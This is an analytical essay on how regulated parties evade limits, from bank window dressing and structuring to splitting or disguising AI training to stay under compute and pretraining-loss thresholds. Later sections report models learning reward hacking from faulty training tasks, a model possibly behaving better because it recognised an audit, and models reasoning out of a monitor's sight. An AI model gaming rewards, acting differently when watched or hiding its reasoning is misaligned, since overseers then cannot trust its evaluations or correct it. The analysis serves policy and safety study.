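Suppose a sponsor packages $1 billion of loans into securities and keeps $50 million of them. It has lent carelessly, and the securities lose 10% of their value, so it loses $5 million. If it could buy default insurance on those securities, the insurer would cover the loss and the sponsor would have no reason to be careful next time. An interest-rate hedge would pay the same amount whether the sponsor had chosen its borrowers well or badly, because one lender's bad loans don't change interest rates. The sponsor can therefore protect itself from rate changes and still have a reason to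 choose well.

Sponsors may also bet against an index of securities, as long as no single deal of theirs makes up more than 10% of it and their deals together make up no more than 20%. In the example, a 10% fall in a deal that makes up a tenth of the index would reduce the index by 1%, so a $50 million bet against the index would recover only $500,000 of the $5 million loss. The sponsor could recover the full loss with a $500 million bet, but $450 million of that would be a bet against other companies' loans, and the sponsor could lose far more than $5 million if those loans did well.

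Regulation RR also bars sponsors from borrowing against the securities they must keep unless they remain liable for the whole debt. Otherwise, a sponsor could borrow nearly the full value of those securities and offer nothing else as collateral. If the securities became worthless, the sponsor could keep the borrowed money and let the lender take the securities.

For most types of loan, these restrictions end once two years have passed and both the loans and the securities have been paid down to a third of their original value. For home loans, they end after five to seven years, depending on how fast borrowers repay. A sponsor can then sell or hedge what it kept, so the rule gives it less reason to worry about loans that fail late.

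A rule that requires someone to hold an asset works only if it also requires them to keep the financial exposure that comes with it. A company could apply this to an executive's share requirement too. If it counted the collared shares in the first example as 26,000, the executive would have to buy more shares or remove the collar.

### Votes without a stake

Company law usually gives shareholders votes because they bear the consequences of the company's decisions. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) describes how investors can hedge their shares but keep the votes, a practice it calls *empty voting*. The company still counts these investors' shares, even though they no longer have a financial reason to want it to do well.

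In a well-known case, the drug company Mylan agreed in 2004 to buy a rival, King Pharmaceuticals, at a high price. Perry, a hedge fund, owned about 7 million King shares. It bought 9.9% of Mylan so it could vote for the deal, and hedged those shares so it wouldn't lose money if their price fell. Every extra dollar Mylan paid per King share would have been worth about $7 million to Perry, so one of Mylan's largest shareholders wanted Mylan to overpay. The companies abandoned the deal in 2005.

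Investors can also do the reverse and keep the exposure without the votes. Bettis and colleagues describe hedge funds that used swaps to build an effective stake of more than 5% in the US railway company CSX before a fight over its board. Investors normally have to disclose a stake of that size, but the funds argued that they didn't have to because the swaps carried no votes. The banks on the other side of such swaps usually buy the shares to protect themselves, so a fund may be able to get those shares when it needs to vote.

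An investor can vote shares it has held only briefly, because companies give votes to whoever holds the shares on a particular day, called the *record date*. Hu and Black report that in 2002 the investment firm Laxey Partners voted about 9% of the shares in British Land, a property company, although its economic stake was only about 1%. It had borrowed most of those shares just before the record date.

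### Balance sheets that shrink on reporting day

Banks can also cancel a risk on the day someone measures it and take it back afterwards. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in 2008, did this with transactions it called Repo 105.

In an ordinary *repo*, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. This is really a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. But Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 in cash, and used an accounting rule that let it treat the deal as a sale. It paid off other debts with the cash before the quarter ended, so its assets and debts both appeared smaller. A few days later, it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

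Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet this way at the end of May 2008. This lowered its reported ratio of net assets to equity from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman paid more for these transactions than for ordinary repos, which is hard to explain unless it wanted the lower ratio. Valukas concluded that its accounts were materially misleading, so this was closer to false reporting than the executive's collar was. In 2011 the US accounting standards board removed the test Lehman had relied on.

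Banks also shrink temporarily to reduce the capital they need, a practice called *window dressing*. The Basel Committee scores large banks on how much damage their failure would do to the financial system. The score depends on the bank's share of a large group of banks' total activity in areas such as lending and derivatives trading. A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, rising to 1.5% at 230. For a bank with $800 billion of these assets, a drop from 231 to 229 reduces the requirement by $4 billion. For years, most of the data behind the scores came from a single day at the end of the financial year.

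Deliberate year-end shrinkage is hard to measure because business also changes at that time of year for ordinary reasons. An S&P analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* said its extent had long been unclear. The committee's researchers have since estimated that window dressing explains about half of the year-end contractions they observed, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Banks made particularly large adjustments to their derivatives.

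Three financial industry groups, including the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), replied that the committee didn't have robust evidence of window dressing. Evidence from a related rule makes that hard to accept as a general defence. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market*, found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the US repo market at the end of each quarter. Many of these banks reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, whereas US banks had to report an average.

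Window dressing also raises the scores of banks that don't do it. The scores measure each bank's share of a total, so when other banks shrink, a bank that stays the same size has a larger share. The Basel Committee warned of this effect and of wider consequences for financial stability and monetary policy.

### Averages and dates that banks can't plan for

In 2019 the Basel Committee began to require banks to publish daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside their quarter-end leverage figures (Central Banking, *Basel Committee overhauls leverage ratio to tackle ‘window dressing’*). In March 2024 the committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed basing banks' systemic-importance scores on averages over the year, using daily, month-end or quarter-end figures. The committee saw benefits in daily figures because they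 would remove any incentive to window-dress (Regulation Tomorrow, *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework*, 2024).

To see why the frequency matters, suppose a bank normally has a score of 240 and can reduce it to 225 for ten days at a time.

| Data used for the score | What the bank does | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | Shrinks once | 225 | 1% |
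| Average of quarter-ends | Shrinks once | 236 | 1.5% |
| Average of quarter-ends | Shrinks four times | 225 | 1% |
| Average of month-ends | Shrinks twelve times | 225 | 1% |
| Daily average | Shrinks once | 239.6 | 1.5% |
| Daily average | Shrinks twelve times | 235 | 1.5% |

With quarter-end or month-end figures, the bank can still get the lower requirement by shrinking more often, although it probably loses some business each time. With a daily average, it would have to stay at 225 for more than two-thirds of the year to get its score below 230, so it really would be a smaller bank for most of the year.

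A snapshot works only if the bank can't plan for the date. Supervisors could keep using a single day's figures if they picked the day at random after the year had ended. A bank that shrank for ten days would then have less than a 3% chance of being measured on one of those days. But the score would depend partly on luck, since an ordinary bank might be unusually large on the chosen day. A daily average avoids this problem, though it gives little weight to a brief period of enormous risk.

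The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October, along with a consultation on the wider scoring method. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, and the US version is still under way. Onepoint's *Basel III Endgame*, a consultancy's account of the US proposal, says the proposal would replace the figures for 31 December with daily or monthly averages. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules.

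## Can a limit on training compute be avoided by splitting the work?

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for tax evasion and money laundering. Customers may deposit any amount, but some split their money into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Regulators dealt with the simplest cases through an *aggregation rule*, which adds related activities together before comparing them with the limit. A bank must treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Three such deposits of $9,000 at one bank on a Monday therefore lead to a report, but the rule doesn't catch the same deposits if they are made at three banks or on three different days.

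In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was honestly earned. Lawyers call this *structuring*. Waldemar Ratzlaff owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of that size, then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. He bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, and the aggregation rule didn't cover them because each came from a different bank.

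The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaff v. United States* (1994). The statute punished people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not only that he wanted to avoid the report. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Tax officials used the wider offence to seize money from shopkeepers who had earned it legally but deposited it in small amounts, until Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

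An aggregation rule can be enforced without proof of intent, but only if someone can see all the parts. A ban on structuring can apply even when nobody added up the parts at the time, though a prosecutor then has to prove why the person separated them.

### What the AI laws count

Several laws place extra duties on the developers of AI models that take more than a set amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

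C ≈ 6 × P × D.

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

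The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *provider*, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers above it to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As with cash deposits, crossing any of these thresholds is legal but brings extra duties.

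| What counts towards the total? | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| An earlier model that the developer builds on | Yes, if it reuses the model's parameters | Yes, if it modifies the model |
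| An earlier model that only served as a teacher | No | Not mentioned |

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers.

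The guidelines also prevent a provider from avoiding the limit by splitting training over time. They count a model from the start of its large pre-training run, and treat everything the provider does to it afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 0.8 × 10²⁴ on three occasions. The total passes 10²⁵ on the third, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

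These totals are approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can't easily check the estimates, because developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

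### Less than a third at a time

The Commission treats an unrelated company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It considers using more than a third of the original model's training compute an indication of such a change. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

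Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a third of its training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. Four unrelated companies then train it further, each starting from the previous company's version.

| Who modifies the model | Compute added | Share of the original | Total behind the model | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Company B | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
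| Company C | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Company D | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| One company doing all of it at once | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 120% | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The guidelines contain no clause that adds successive modifications together. It also isn't clear whether one company that modifies a model four times has made four modifications or one. The phrase "original model" is ambiguous too. If it means the first model in the chain, four modifications that each use just under a third of that model's compute can multiply the total by up to 1 + 4/3, or about 2.3. If it means the version each company received, the allowance grows at every step, and four modifications can multiply the total by up to (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2.

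The gap is most problematic just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.6 × 10²⁴, the finished model has used 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the first company's model is still below the threshold, and the second company isn't a provider under the one-third test because it added only 32.5% of the original compute, so neither clearly has to notify the Commission.

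The Commission could still act in such a case. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission can decide that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That power partly serves the same purpose as the ban on structuring, but it depends on what the model can do, not on why anyone divided the training. The Commission calls the one-third criterion forward-looking because few modifications now meet it.

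California's law has a different gap, which appears when companies split the training between them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used more than 10²⁶ itself. Read literally, the law would count the model as a frontier model but neither company as a frontier developer. A court could avoid this by deciding that the second company also "used" the first company's compute.

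The same question arises if both companies have one owner. Under SB 53, a developer has further duties if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue, but the clauses on compute don't mention affiliates. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act defines a frontier developer in the same way. The EU guidelines handle this case better, because they count work that a subsidiary does on the provider's behalf.

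### Retraining under another name

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for gaps like these when the main US threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. In their example, a developer whose model is below the threshold wants a more capable one. Training a new model would exceed the threshold, so the developer keeps training the old one on general data and calls it fine-tuning. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would apparently have left a similar gap, since it counted fine-tuning only for models already above 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 closed that gap by adding a developer's later training to the original run.

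Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training and many people do it. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. So they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model.

Their calculation uses a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to past training runs, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to C^−0.15. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so they wanted a fall of 2% before they would call it a real improvement. That takes

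0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that fine-tuning should count whenever it exceeds that share, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

Without those last words, the 15% floor would be as easy to avoid by splitting the work as the Commission's one-third threshold. A developer could add 14% five times, increasing the compute by 70%, and none of it would count. But a regulator should add together only modifications that build on one another. If 80,000 people each fine-tune their own copy of Llama, no single model contains all of their work.

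The 15% figure doesn't guarantee that smaller amounts are harmless. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved a language model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

### Teachers, enlarged models and mergers

A developer can also divide the work between an old model and a new one. In *knowledge distillation*, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos report experiments in which the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, and they suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then be counted as if it had used 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold.

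Their third gap is *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues from there instead of starting afresh. They estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and they want regulators to allow for the saving. At the top of that range, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would otherwise take 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines now cover part of this, because a developer that starts from existing parameters has to include the compute that produced them. (The fourth gap, extra computation when a model answers questions, shifts the effort to something the laws don't count.)

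Lawmakers haven't adopted the proposed multiplier for distillation. The Commission counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains that including the teacher's training compute is difficult because nobody can reliably work out how much of it goes into improving the new model's data.

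Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The amended law drops that clause, so it no longer covers small distilled models. It also drops a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million, so it now covers cheaper runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers sometimes train several models separately and then combine them. Whether a compute threshold covers the combined model can depend on how the regulator counts the compute. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and builds them into one large model with ten specialised parts. If the regulator adds up the compute, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the European threshold. If it counts only the largest of the ten, the figure is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model isn't covered.

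Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the models' compute totals, because a combination of this kind may use existing abilities without creating new ones. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and that regulators might have to start adding the totals together if anyone did. For models merged by blending their parameters, they recommend adding the totals from the start and counting any shared ancestor's compute only once. The Commission chose the safer option and counts the compute used to produce all the parameters that go into the combined model.

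Erben and colleagues expect this kind of problem to recur. They warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting".

### Does a smaller count mean a weaker model?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because using less compute produces a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. By the scaling law above, a developer who halves a training run's compute to stay under the threshold multiplies the model's prediction error by 2^0.15, an increase of about 11%. The rule therefore does some good even if the regulator never examines the model. By contrast, a company that lowers its score on a particular test to avoid regulation might give up very little capability.

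The argument assumes that the model's design and training algorithm stay the same. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

Their argument is a good answer to a developer who shrinks a training run, but it doesn't apply to developers who split one. The four companies in the earlier table don't use any less compute between them. The last company ends up with a model trained on a total of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is presumably about as capable as if one company had done all the extra training.

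Heim and Koessler are right again if the parts are never combined. Ten separate models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each can't be expected to match one trained with 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about *ensembles*, which send each question to the most suitable of several models or pick the best of the models' answers. An ensemble typically has no abilities that all of its members lack. Splitting therefore preserves the danger mainly when the work accumulates in one set of parameters. A rule that tracked those parameters from owner to owner and added up all the compute used to train them would count every company's share.

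Heim and Koessler would count less compute than either the EU or California does. They recommended measuring only pre-training, because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and measuring again after every change would burden developers. This fairly described practice in 2024, when developers had no legal reason to do more fine-tuning, but a rule that ignored fine-tuning would have given them a reason to move more of their training into it.

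Training practice has also changed. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the pre-training stage. Their later study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly updates the final model. Developers could skip detailed tracking of minor techniques only if those techniques together used less than 20% of the total. Because the allowance applies to the sum, a developer couldn't enlarge it by dividing the work into more steps.

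### One run on scattered machines

A developer could also train a single model on chips spread across many sites. This wouldn't lower the legal count, because a FLOP counts wherever it takes place. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP this way without disclosing it would be breaking California's law, but regulators might not notice. They can find a large training run partly by finding the enormous data centre it needs, and some researchers have proposed that owners should register every cluster of AI chips above a certain size. If the chips at each site stayed below that size, the owner would obey the registration rule while breaking the rule on training.

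Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated what this would cost. The last column of the table shows how much compute a single, well-planned data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Training compute reached | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
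| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The cheapest option for the first row slightly overshoots its target. From the second row to the third, the cost rises about 120-fold but the equivalent compute only about threefold. A developer who evaded the Californian threshold this way would spend billions of dollars on a model that an ordinary data centre could match with a fifth of the compute. At that scale, Heim and Koessler's argument partly holds for dispersed training too, because dispersal weakens the model. The European threshold is easier to evade, since many companies could afford $31 million.

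These figures come from a simulation. Rahman extrapolated from smaller published experiments and generally assumed that efficiency would fall beyond the sizes researchers have tested. Better methods could therefore make dispersed training cheaper than the table shows.

Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and a registration rule for clusters based on their memory as well as their speed. Most of these measures don't require an inspector to recognise a training run from the outside, since someone who buys $3.8 billion of hardware leaves invoices and has employees who know what it is for.

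Erben and colleagues also suggest borrowing an idea from banking. Regulators could require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify customers who use more than a certain amount, although it is unclear whether the AI Act gives them the authority to do so. Each cloud company would see only its own customers, just as each of Ratzlaff's banks saw only one cheque, so somebody would still have to combine the companies' reports.

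## What happens when a limit counts one input and progress comes from another?

In *substitution*, a company does less of the work that a rule counts and more of other work that serves the same end. This differs from splitting a training run between companies, which together still do all the counted work. How much substitution weakens the rule depends on how well the other work can replace the counted work.

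Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between pretraining (x) and reinforcement learning (y). With no rule, it puts 50 into each. A rule then limits x to 10, and the developer moves the other 40 units to y.

| How the two stages combine | Capability with no rule | Capability under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other: (x + y)/2 | 50 | 50 |
| Each can partly replace the other: √(xy) | 50 | 30 |
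| Neither can replace the other: min(x, y) | 50 | 10 |

In the first row, complying with the limit does not slow progress at all, while in the last row the extra reinforcement learning achieves nothing. In November and December 2026, AI researchers argued about a real proposal to limit pretraining, and much of their disagreement was about which row is closest to the truth.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

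A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that always narrowed the next token to eight equally likely options would have a perplexity of 8.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published results that OpenAI had kept private from tests of 13 models on samples of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.14 and 2.08.

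Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict an enormous body of data. If so, a limit on prediction restrains the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure prediction loss before reinforcement learning starts, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. A limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute could fall below a compute threshold, but the loss limit would apply just as before.

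*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and also expects current ways of checking models' behaviour to get worse. Developers would therefore agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

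There may be little time to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, its loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes: companies' figures are hard to compare, the figures aren't tied to any test result that calls for action, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

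The first weakness comes partly from measuring loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, the average is 0.6 when the word is two tokens and 0.4 when it is three. Regulators could fix this by dividing total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

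### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table uses figures from two accounts of the post, Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

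| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses look much lower only because Anthropic measures them on different text and in different units. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are *reasoning models*, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They gained 15.5 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A rule that kept loss above 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher.

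Anthropic's index relies mostly on private benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so outsiders can't reproduce these scores. The research group Epoch AI runs a public index that isn't directly comparable but gives similar figures of 143 for o1 and 147 for o3. On that index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

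The example of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that a limit on loss alone would not work. It is a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal, because "other measurements" could include a capability score. But then the capability score would have stopped o3, rather than the limit on loss.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, they could, for example, change how quickly they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train the model on an objective other than next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to. They would lose little by doing this, because customers buy the finished model and don't care about its pretraining loss. But to lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

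Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give tokens containing a Z zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A less extreme version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Each would add about 92 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.092. At the rate of progress since early 2026, that would hide seven months of improvement.

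An auditor who read the training code would notice this trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new way of cutting text into tokens or training a model to predict several tokens at once. They suggest that auditors could give a model a little extra training to see whether it reveals abilities the company has hidden.

### Would more reinforcement learning be safer?

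Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and train them much more with reinforcement learning. They might even move some ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

This would matter even if capabilities grew more slowly, because reinforcement learning has its own dangers. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

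Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In Anthropic's automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This suggests that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align, but four models are a very small sample. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

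OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a better pretrained model can do more without writing down its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan agrees this is happening but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. If Kaplan is right, though, substitution could leave people less safe than no limit would, which is worse than vacuous compliance.

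### How much would the limit slow progress?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on pretraining loss set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have had almost no effect until 2026.

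A limit that counted only reinforcement learning would instead miss gains from pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned early on that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would miss gains from reasoning. It also suggested that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the substitution directly by fitting a formula to 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on the capabilities index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast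 (margin of error 35% to 75%).

A limit on loss would therefore slow progress by about half at most, if the same pattern holds for the leading companies. Ivanov isn't sure it does. The models in the study came from developers who were free to improve both stages, and under a limit developers would probably put more effort into the later stage.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would still welcome the limit. They see its failure to cover later training as a reason to add other limits, and they expect people would notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that more reinforcement learning could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

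They also warn about *overhang*, meaning progress that builds up unused. Companies under the limit would keep discovering better ways to pretrain models. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, a company could apply all those discoveries at once and nearly catch up with where it would have been without the limit. The discoveries could also leak to a rival that had never agreed to the limit. They think overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more harm than the earlier delay did good. They conclude that the limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI, and would be better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

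### Compute thresholds miss the same gains

The laws that set compute thresholds count operations from reinforcement learning and pretraining equally. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, argues that operations spent on reasoning training improve a model far more than those spent on pretraining. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 77% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the figures were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although it isn't certain that o1 was built on that model.

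By the scaling law in the previous section, 10% more pretraining compute would have cut the prediction error by only about 1.4%. Part of o1's gain came from letting it think longer when it answers, which uses compute that a training threshold doesn't count. Tools such as web search add further ability without any training. But Epoch AI stresses that reasoning training works only on a strong pretrained model, so pretraining and reasoning training belong in the middle row of the table at the start of this section.

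Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold even when nobody tries to avoid it. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, and many of them far less. Some of those models had been among the most capable in the world. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

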